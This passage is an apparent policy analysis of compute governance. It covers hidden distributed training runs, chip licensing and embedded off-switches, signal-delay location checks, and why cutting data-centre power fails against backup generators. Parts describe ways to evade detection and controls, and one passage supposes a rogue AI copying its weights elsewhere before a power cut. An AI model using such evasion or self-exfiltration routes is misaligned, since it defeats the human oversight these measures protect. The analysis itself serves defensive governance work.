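The GH200 is an Nvidia chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory, and the A100 is a slower, cheaper predecessor. The costs exclude electricity, buildings and staff.

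Returns fall quickly after the second row. Spending $91 million instead of $31 million doubles the effective compute, but a well-proportioned run would need only about a fifth more compute to match the $91 million model than to match the $31 million one. In the last row, the developer trains a model with 180 billion weights on 51 times the ideal amount of text. The run legally counts as 10²⁶ FLOP, but a single data centre could produce an equally good model with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about what GPT-4 took in 2023, and a twenty-fourth of what Grok 4 took.

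Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as current frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Rahman points out that developers often overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheaper to run. χ therefore penalises moderate overtraining too heavily, but 51 times the ideal amount is far from moderate.

The last row is also expensive because most of its chips are idle. At 40% of their rated speed, 75,296 H100s could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 740 days. Rahman's figures imply that they do about a fifteenth of that. Each copy of the model is split across two nodes here, so the chips are presumably waiting for intermediate results to arrive over a slow connection.

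### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has tried anything like most of the runs in the table. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies, including the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The estimates extrapolate from these results to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the finding that distributed training can cross the existing thresholds to be robust, but considers the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. With more cautious assumptions about pipeline parallelism, a run on 2,000 nodes loses about half of its quality-adjusted compute.

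The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is just over a third of the effective compute in the first row and a two-hundredth of that in the last. It was still a useful test of Rahman's model, which predated the results. The results were better than the model predicted. Rahman had assumed that updates could be compressed only 16-fold, and afterwards raised this to 150-fold.

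One run has since used a larger model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 separate A100s in five American data centres. The run showed that the system works at this size, but it stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens and did not produce a useful model. It used roughly 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a much larger run. In late July, Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still treated the 72-billion-weight model as the record, and no larger finished run seems to have appeared since.

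Some of Rahman's assumptions favour the developer. One is that a secret run could realistically last two years, even though every extra month gives somebody a chance to notice it. Rahman argues that a six-month limit would not change the overall conclusion. However, the two-node run would reach only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so the developer would need at least four times as many chips.

Another assumption is that there is enough good training text. Rahman estimates that the largest runs need tens of trillions of text fragments, already more than developers have collected from the open web. That estimate looks too low for the 10²⁶ run. A model with 180 billion weights would process about 235 trillion fragments, at six operations per weight for each fragment. The developer would have to repeat the same text many times, and the model would learn less from each repetition.

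The estimates for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP are much more reliable because they need the least extrapolation. The cheapest run uses only two copies of a model not much larger than Covenant-72B.

### Ways to find or deter hidden runs

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, assuming that a government manages to introduce them.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
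|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | high | low | very low | yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |

Slow connections would make a distributed training run much more expensive. At 30 megabits per second, the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $119 million instead of $31 million, and at 10 megabits per second it costs $2.8 billion. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, and a government could hardly slow everyone's internet to a thirtieth of that. It also couldn't easily limit only suspicious customers, because it doesn't know who they are. A developer with hundreds of thousands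 of dollars' worth of chips at each site can also afford a better connection.

Monitoring internet traffic is an even less promising way to detect such a run. Most traffic is encrypted, so investigators would see only its volume and destination. A node in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run can operate on less than 40 megabits per second, and the developer can vary the timing of transfers or route the data through intermediaries without slowing the chips down.

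Rahman has more hope for a registry that records who owns each chip, combined with chips that can prove where they are. Splitting a run wastes compute, so a developer needs more chips than it would in a single data centre and has more to hide. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10²⁵ run at 100 megabits per second would cost about three times as much as for centralised training. The weakness is that most existing chips cannot report their location. Newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so a developer could add old, unregistered ones to a run.

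Whistleblower rewards need no new technology. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman would extend the rewards to reports of secret training. Hundreds of sites need many people to install and repair the machines, and any of them might report it. The purchases also leave records, and a private company would struggle to hide $441 million of spending on AI chips from investigators.

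Rahman modelled a limit on speed alone and proposed adding a memory threshold. Scher and colleagues' treaty now includes that threshold, presumably at Rahman's suggestion. It targets slow chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. With the threshold in place, the largest model that fits on an undeclared node has about 91 billion weights. The developer then needs about five times as many nodes to get a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10²⁵ run rises by about half, to roughly $46 million.

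That is a modest increase for someone with $31 million to spend. The threshold also doesn't affect the cheapest and the most expensive runs in Rahman's results, since both use nodes of 16 H100s, exactly the limit. Better pipeline parallelism would make the threshold even less effective. In the Orion-100B run, each participant held only a slice of the model on a single chip, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Cruz attributes this speed to a technique that shrinks intermediate results 64-fold without loss. If the technique holds up in longer runs, a node's memory will no longer limit the size of the model.

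Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's sites 18 times a year. Finding one node may lead inspectors to the others. But Rahman warns against visiting the sites one at a time, because the remaining nodes can continue without the one inspectors have found.

Most of these measures work better against large operations. A run on two nodes needs a handful of people, 32 chips and two rooms with a good power supply. Of the four measures Rahman recommends, the registry is probably the only one with a good chance of catching it.

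### When one site loses power

If inspectors find a site and cut its power, they can hold up a whole training run that uses the original version of DiLoCo, because every site waits for all the others at the end of each round. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google removed this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, with the aim of keeping training going when hardware fails.

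In this system, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program called the syncer collects updates in the background, merges them and sends back the result. It needs updates from only a minimum number of groups, which was one in most experiments. If more updates arrive within a short grace period, it includes those too. A group that has been offline copies the current state of the model from another group and rejoins.

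*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight groups, the cluster as a whole never stopped training, and it spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58% when it could continue without the failed chips and 27% when it could not. The finished models were about equally good. Random failures of single chips are much less severe than a deliberate power cut at several sites, but the paper reports that training also continued after the loss of entire groups. Google has used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

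If eight equal sites train a model this way, cutting the power at one of them removes about an eighth of the computing and has little other effect. The developer can also add replacements during the run. One experiment started with four groups and had up to sixteen at times, and training finished in 62% of the usual time. Covenant-72B also had spare capacity. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 17, so a substitute was nearly always ready. When participation fell for a while, the organisers extended the training schedule.

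Cutting off only some of the nodes slows a run without ending it. If the authorities found 33 of the 34 nodes in Rahman's 10²⁵ run, the last one would need about 25 years to finish alone. The more immediate problem is that each node in that run holds a complete copy of the partly trained model, so whoever controls the last one can copy the weights to new machines and continue from there. To end such a run, the authorities would have to cut off all the nodes at roughly the same time and then seize or erase the disks.

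The syncer is another possible target, because merging stops without it. But it runs on ordinary processors, which limits on AI chips would not cover, and the developer could start a new one elsewhere from any site's copy of the model.

Large companies have a different reason to split training among sites, the shortage of electricity that led Microsoft to link its Fairwater sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, which would use about eight times the power of Colossus 2. One developer builds data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The data centres could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

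In this design, the sites exchange results after every step, about once every five seconds, instead of using DiLoCo. Each exchange has to take less than a quarter of a second. Even a fast business internet connection could handle only a model with about 560 million weights, and the example has 72 trillion, so the sites need a dedicated fibre network. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen the run by five days at most. Some practical evidence for such designs comes from NVIDIA, which trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site.

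Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer one big campus where they can get the power, since using many sites means more permits, more complicated engineering and more connections that can fail. If a developer did use many sites, they would be easy to find and have a single owner, and a government might not need to reach all of them. In Epoch AI's design, each site waits for all the others after every step, so a power cut at one would stall the other 22 until engineers removed it from the network. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other 22 would keep training.

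## Limits and off-switches built into chips

Authorities can cut the power only at sites they have found, and a dispersed training run can survive the loss of a few sites. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop by themselves, wherever they are. An owner could block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet, so most designs use permits instead. The chip runs only while it holds a valid permit and stops if the permit isn't renewed, an arrangement known as a dead man's switch.

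### Permits that run out

The simplest design is offline licensing, in which the chip needs no internet connection because its owner can deliver the permit, or licence, on a storage device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

A licence is a small file that states which chip it is for, its own serial number and how much running time it allows. A regulator signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip then goes through these steps:

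1. When it starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the signature, the name of the chip and whether the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the running time to a meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip is on.
4. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. It does no more computing until it gets one.

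The meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. An H100 runs at a little under 2 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about six days.

A chip without a licence can neither train a model nor run one, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the chip is doing. Licensing would therefore cover a private machine running Kimi K3, which most caps on training do not cover.

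Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a gentler variant from the research institute RAND, in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses similar technology to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But even at 1% of its normal performance, a site as large as Colossus 2 would match the speed of nearly 15,000 H100s.

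### How long a chip keeps running

Suppose each licence lasts for a time L, and the owner obtains the next one when a time r remains. If the regulator stops issuing licences, the chip keeps running for at least r, if a renewal was about to happen, and at most L + r, if one had just happened. Renewing early also keeps the chip running through any failure of the network or the licensing service that lasts less than r.

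Here is how that works out if owners renew when half a licence remains:

| Licence length | Outage the chip always survives | Time to stop after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 1.5 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 to 36 hours |
| 6 days (about 10¹⁵ cycles) | 3 days | 3 to 9 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 45 days |

A regulator therefore cannot have chips that always stop within an hour and also keep working through a half-day network failure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. With daily licences, about half the chips would have stopped within 24 hours of a refusal. A job that needs all its chips would have stopped as soon as the first one did.

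In Petrie's scheme, owners send the regulator the identity numbers of their chips, the regulator signs the licences, and the chipmaker's servers distribute them. Most of this could be automated. Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in the decision.

An owner who saves up licences can run a chip for much longer than the table shows. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

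Existing chips may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of memory that nobody can rewrite. If recording each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits allow only 100 licences over the chip's life. To cover five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, which is too long to wait in an emergency. Petrie's alternative, in which the chip requests fresh approval every time, needs no such record but makes the system more complicated.

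Licensing could also fix a weakness of power cut-offs, which work only while the power stays off. In this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. It can restart only if the owner has an unused licence.

### Thousands of small locks

Firmware is a single barrier, and someone with the right equipment might get around it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of tiny locks, called security blocks, across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

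When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero and generates a long random number. The owner sends these numbers to whoever authorises the chip's use, who signs a licence for each one and sends the licences back. Each block checks the signature on its licence and tops up its allowance. Every operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or passing data in the right direction, so the chip's results become useless.

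An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. This would take thousands of accurate edits on every chip, and the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for most common circuit-editing tools to target.

The random numbers also make it much harder to stockpile licences. A block that has lost power generates a new number, so a licence for the old one no longer works. When electricity returned after a power cut, the chip would stay off until the authoriser approved a restart. However, the allowance counts operations, not days, so an owner who expected a refusal could leave the chips on but idle and save the remaining allowance for later.

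The design is meant to stop people unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and its main assumed adversary is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Petrie treats resisting a government that possesses the chips as a more ambitious goal. Ansari argues that a realistic standard for such hardware is to make tampering visible, as inspectors do with seals at nuclear sites. This seems sensible for declared data centres, but someone still has to visit the chip to see the damage, and much of the hardware's appeal was that it would avoid such visits.

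### Limits on connections and total work

A less drastic measure is to restrict which chips can work together. In a "fixed set", a chip has fast links to an approved group of other chips and only slow links to everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links. This could let a regulator limit how many chips can be connected, and would also help protect model weights from theft.

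Ansari describes a proposal to limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second of communication outside an approved group, or fixed set. But the Covenant-72B run needed only about a seventieth of that rate for uploads. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their proposal but concede that the long-term usefulness of these sets is increasingly questionable because training can work at such low rates. A fixed set also does not stop a model that fits on one eight-chip machine.

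Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines hardware limits, chip tracking and legal controls so that governments could halt training above an agreed level. The most direct hardware limit is a cap on FLOP, enforced by a chip that counts its own operations and halts at the threshold. H100s already have counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined attacker.

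If each chip counts only its own work, a developer can split a large training run into many small ones. The proposal's stronger version would seal every chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors each instruction. Whenever a chip passes on an intermediate result, this processor attaches a receipt for the computing that went into it, and the next chip's processor adds its own share. The receipts then show how much computing it took to get from the random numbers that training started with to the finished weights.

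Moving a half-trained model to another site would not reset the count, as long as the chips at both sites had the extra processor. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the necessary research to take several years.

They also propose "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training so that the model runs only on approved hardware. This could keep private copies from spreading, though the original developer could still misuse the model. They cite an estimate of one to five years for model locking.

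### Checking where a chip is

Location checks can show inspectors where to find a chip, but they don't stop it from running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method based on signal delay. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a short message. The chip signs its reply with its own unique key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

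No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or just have a poor connection.

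Owners can exploit this uncertainty by slowing replies down. They can also use an unusually fast private line, so that a distant chip looks closer than it is, or take over one of the servers. The check works only when the chip is installed and online, so it cannot detect a theft from a warehouse.

Requiring a chip to send a signed reply has an advantage over looking at labels, because a dummy server cannot sign one. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

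Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software now uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the software.

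Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

American law may soon require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting whether anyone has diverted them to a country such as China. A House committee approved this requirement, in the Chip Security Act, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. On December 3, the last congressional leader whose consent the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the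 act will probably become law, but it had not by early December.

The committee's version of the act does not require anyone to add location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), and Eastland reports that the text has changed little since. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company and location signals as possible mechanisms under the act.

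The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It would apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not affect a data centre in Tennessee.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (needing only engineering work), needing research, and speculative. Location checks are the only mechanism in this table that has clearly advanced since April 2026.

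| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | State in December 2026 | Can it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | near-term | in use on over 100,000 chips | no |
| Offline licensing | needs research to resist strong attackers | paper design | yes |
| Embedded off-switches | needs research | paper design | yes |
| Fixed sets | speculative in chips, near-term for outside limits on cluster size | proposal | no, limits clusters |
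| FLOP caps in chips | needs research | paper design, though basic counters exist | yes, at the cap |
| Approval by several governments | speculative | no prototype known in April | yes, by refusing |

Chips on sale today can help to show where they are, but the mechanisms that would stop them exist only on paper. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for firmware licensing would take three months and that the system could be in use within a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues also rate it as easy to introduce but give it low resistance to tampering, which largely explains why their rating differs from Ansari's. The remaining obstacle is that chipmakers don't want firmware licensing.

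### The chipmakers' objection

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. Nvidia denied it the following month in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also rejects the idea of building off-switches into chips. It argues that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because whoever gained control of the switch could disable the hardware. Nvidia's products are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous.

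The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged trust in the systems that used it.

The designers have answers to some of these concerns. Licensing would not be secret, since owners would apply for every licence themselves. In Petrie's main embedded design, the blocks hold only public keys, so the chip contains no secret for a thief to extract. Manufacturers could also mix several independent types of block, so that a fault in one type need not unlock the chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could leave most medical and industrial equipment unaffected.

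But thousands of locks give little protection if one key opens them all. Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the key is destroyed, the chips stop working permanently. A thief with the chipmaker's signing key could produce firmware with no limit. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips and a rule that several parties must sign each licence.

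The last remedy makes the chips harder to misuse, but requiring more signatures also makes the off-switch easier to misuse. Suppose nine governments hold keys and six must sign to keep the chips running. A thief would need six keys, but any four governments could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, theft would be even harder, but a single government could shut down everyone's chips, and so could a broken computer in one capital.

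Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen when one party fails to respond, and thinks many states would not accept anyone else controlling such a switch. That seems to me the hardest part of Nvidia's objection to answer, because better engineering doesn't change who controls the switch.

Nvidia has changed its practice on tracking chips, but not on switches that disable them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, however, Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them. Fleet Intelligence was originally optional, but Nvidia is now making it compulsory for some customers.

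### Chips already sold

Embedded off-switches have to be part of a chip from the start, so nobody can add them to the millions of chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls inside chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work began now, that point would not be reached until the middle of 2032 at the earliest.

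The old chips will not wear out by then. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, roughly 98% would still work after five years. They would also become more useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a model keeps falling threefold each year, sixteen H100s in mid-2032 could train a model that would take about 6,700 H100s the same time to train today.

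Firmware licensing could work on some of these chips, since Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features. But the owner would have to install the update and then prove that the chip cannot return to the old version. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory by law or, failing that, a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. Those conditions might persuade a cloud company that buys new hardware every year, but they would have little effect on someone who already has sixteen chips and wants no more. An American rule would also not cover the data centres in China that run on Huawei chips.

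## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

The AI chips already in use have no built-in off-switch, but all of them need electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control. In order, they are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre's operator, forced disconnection from the network, and disconnection of the site from the grid. The last step is the most costly and least precise. The report calls it "at best a weak backstop", partly because engineers design data centres to keep running without the grid.

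### From the substation to the rack

Electricity reaches a large data centre over high-voltage lines, and transformers at a substation lower the voltage. The current then passes through the site's main switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers that usually connects the backup generators too. From there it goes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has batteries to cover any gap in supply. Power distribution units then divide the current among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

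Opening a breaker cuts off everything downstream of it, unless another source feeds in below that point.

| Where the circuit opens | Who can open it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line or substation | utility, usually by remote control | a fraction of a second after the command | the whole site, on batteries and then generators |
| Grid breaker in the main switchgear | site operator | the same by remote control, minutes by hand | the whole site, on batteries and then generators |
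| Generators | site operator | seconds at each machine | the whole site if it has grid power, otherwise until the batteries are empty |
| UPS output | site operator | seconds to minutes | servers on other UPS units |
| Distribution unit | site technicians | seconds, once they are there | servers with a second feed or a battery in the rack |
| Single rack | site technicians or the customer renting it | seconds, once they are there | every other rack |

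Circuit breakers act very fast. In a 2024 disturbance, automatic equipment on a power line cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. In a deliberate shutdown, nearly all the delay would come from deciding to act and reaching the right people.

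Many servers have two power supplies on separate feeds, either of which can carry the full load. Opening one feed therefore stops nothing.

The position of the batteries also affects how quickly cutting the power stops the servers. NERC distinguishes centralised UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts from small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts that sit in the racks. A 10-megawatt data centre needs two to five of the large units, not counting spares, or about 2,500 to 3,300 of the small ones. If the batteries are in the racks, the servers will keep running for a few minutes even after a technician opens every breaker in the building.

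### Emergency power-off buttons

Some computer rooms already have a button that cuts off the batteries too, to protect firefighters. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) explains that a fire crew could shut off a building's main supply and then enter a computer room with a water hose while equipment is still running on a UPS. Lamendola, in *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips*, gives the same warning about backup generators.

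The rules for the button are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, the model rulebook for wiring in the United States. Section 645.10 requires a control at the room's main exit doors to disconnect the computing equipment and the room's own air conditioning. Under section 645.11, the control must also disconnect any uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in the room, including its battery. Pressing the button typically closes a contact, which sends current to a coil in each circuit breaker to open it.

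However, Article 645 is optional. A building official who posts as jar546 explains in *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645* that designers may use simpler wiring methods if they install the button and meet five other conditions. Designers who follow the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out, and the draft of the code's 2026 edition keeps that choice. The official admits to having wrongly enforced the requirement for years, during which no designer pointed out the exemption.

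Operators have a strong reason to use the exemption. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, IT managers dread these buttons because a single button can bring down a critical network.

Even where the button exists, it covers only one room, and somebody has to press it at the door. Shutting down a campus with dozens of computer rooms would require many people, or a way to trigger all the buttons together.

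### Why losing the grid is not a shutdown

Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, a power engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how a data centre keeps computing without interruption when the grid supply falters. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of one AC cycle (a sixtieth of a second in America). The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) then runs the servers from its batteries, and a signal starts the generators.

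Suppose a utility disconnects a 10-megawatt data centre, which can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites vary a lot, but this one has a typical five minutes of battery power and enough diesel for 48 hours.

1. The batteries take over immediately. They hold 10 MW × 5/60 hours, or about 0.8 megawatt-hours.
2. Within a minute, the generators have started and are carrying the load, with at least four minutes of battery power left.
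3. The generators burn roughly 2,700 litres of diesel an hour. The tanks hold about 130,000 litres, enough to produce 480 megawatt-hours.
4. A road tanker brings 30,000 litres, which lasts another 11 hours. With two or three deliveries a day, the site can keep running until the generators need repairs.

The first 48 hours are long enough for a great deal of computing. At 40% of their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would perform

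10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 172,800 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That exceeds the limit at which Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would ban a training run.

Even if the generators failed to start, five minutes could be long enough for a system to copy itself to another site. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send in about two minutes. Anyone planning to cut the power should therefore cut the network first. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

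### Three disturbances in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had at least three large events of this kind since 2024.

In the first incident, on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and NERC found that all of it came from data centres that had switched to backup power.

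The data centres disconnected from the grid without any utility equipment cutting them off. Many had a control that counts voltage disturbances and typically disconnects the site at the third one within a minute, until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid around the third disturbance and stayed off for hours. Backup systems would respond in much the same way to a deliberate cut, so the event is good evidence that they can take over at many sites at once. It is weaker evidence of how long the sites could have lasted without the grid, because their operators could reconnect whenever they wanted.

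A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed on February 17, 2025, according to PJM, the region's grid operator. About 70 data centres disconnected from the grid in the first event and about 40 in the second, according to a Wall Street Journal report that alchristie quotes in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*.

The largest event was on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service and 2,970 megawatts of data centre demand moved to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid as well. PJM puts the total loss of demand at about 3,800 megawatts, three times what Colossus 2 draws.

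Savalia traces this behaviour to cautious settings. Switching to a battery costs an operator almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers can be very expensive, so the equipment switches at the first sign of trouble. Companies also reused the same designs across campuses, so the sites tend to react together.

The American government now uses this backup capacity during power shortages. In July 2026 it told data centres on the East Coast to run their generators so that households would have more power for air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. An emergency order in October prompted PJM to direct large customers to switch to backup power if necessary, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). The Department of Energy said the country had 35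 gigawatts of unused backup generation, enough for 28 sites like Colossus 2.

### Sites with their own power plants

Some data centres run turbines or gas engines all the time and may use the grid as backup. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators and was seeking approval for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers in Texas are using a permit*. At least 38 Texas data centres have received permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators.

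Opening a breaker at the substation does not shut down a data centre that has its own gas and diesel generators. Somebody also has to stop the gas, which might be possible at a valve on the pipeline, and then wait for the diesel to run out. Solar panels with batteries would be even harder to cut off, because they have no fuel supply to interrupt.

The authorities may not know about all of a data centre's generators. In Vineland, New Jersey, a drone revealed 62 gas generators that a data centre had installed without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). An official using permit records to plan a shutdown there would not have known about them.

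Government policy may increase the number of such sites. In February 2026, President Trump signed a non-binding pledge under which technology companies would provide their own electricity, to protect other customers from higher bills. The more companies do this, the less effect disconnecting their data centres from the grid will have.

### Rules for disconnecting large users

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is probably the existing law closest to a power cut-off for data centres. According to Utility Dive, it makes data centres and other large users accept cuts when the grid is short of power. Its main provision concerns "firm load shed", in which the grid operator orders utilities to cut off paying customers to prevent a wider collapse. Utilities must develop a way to reduce the demand of each customer connected at transmission voltage, and install any necessary equipment before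 connecting the customer.

This applies only to customers connected after December 31, 2025, and it exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The law requires utilities to be able to curtail demand on the grid. It does not use the term "remote disconnection", and it does not forbid the customer from running on generators after a curtailment.

A second provision covers new or expanded sites that use more than 75 megawatts and have backup generators for at least half of their demand. In an emergency, once the grid operator has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market, it may require these sites to either start their generators or reduce their demand. A data centre can therefore comply by switching to diesel and keeping every chip running.

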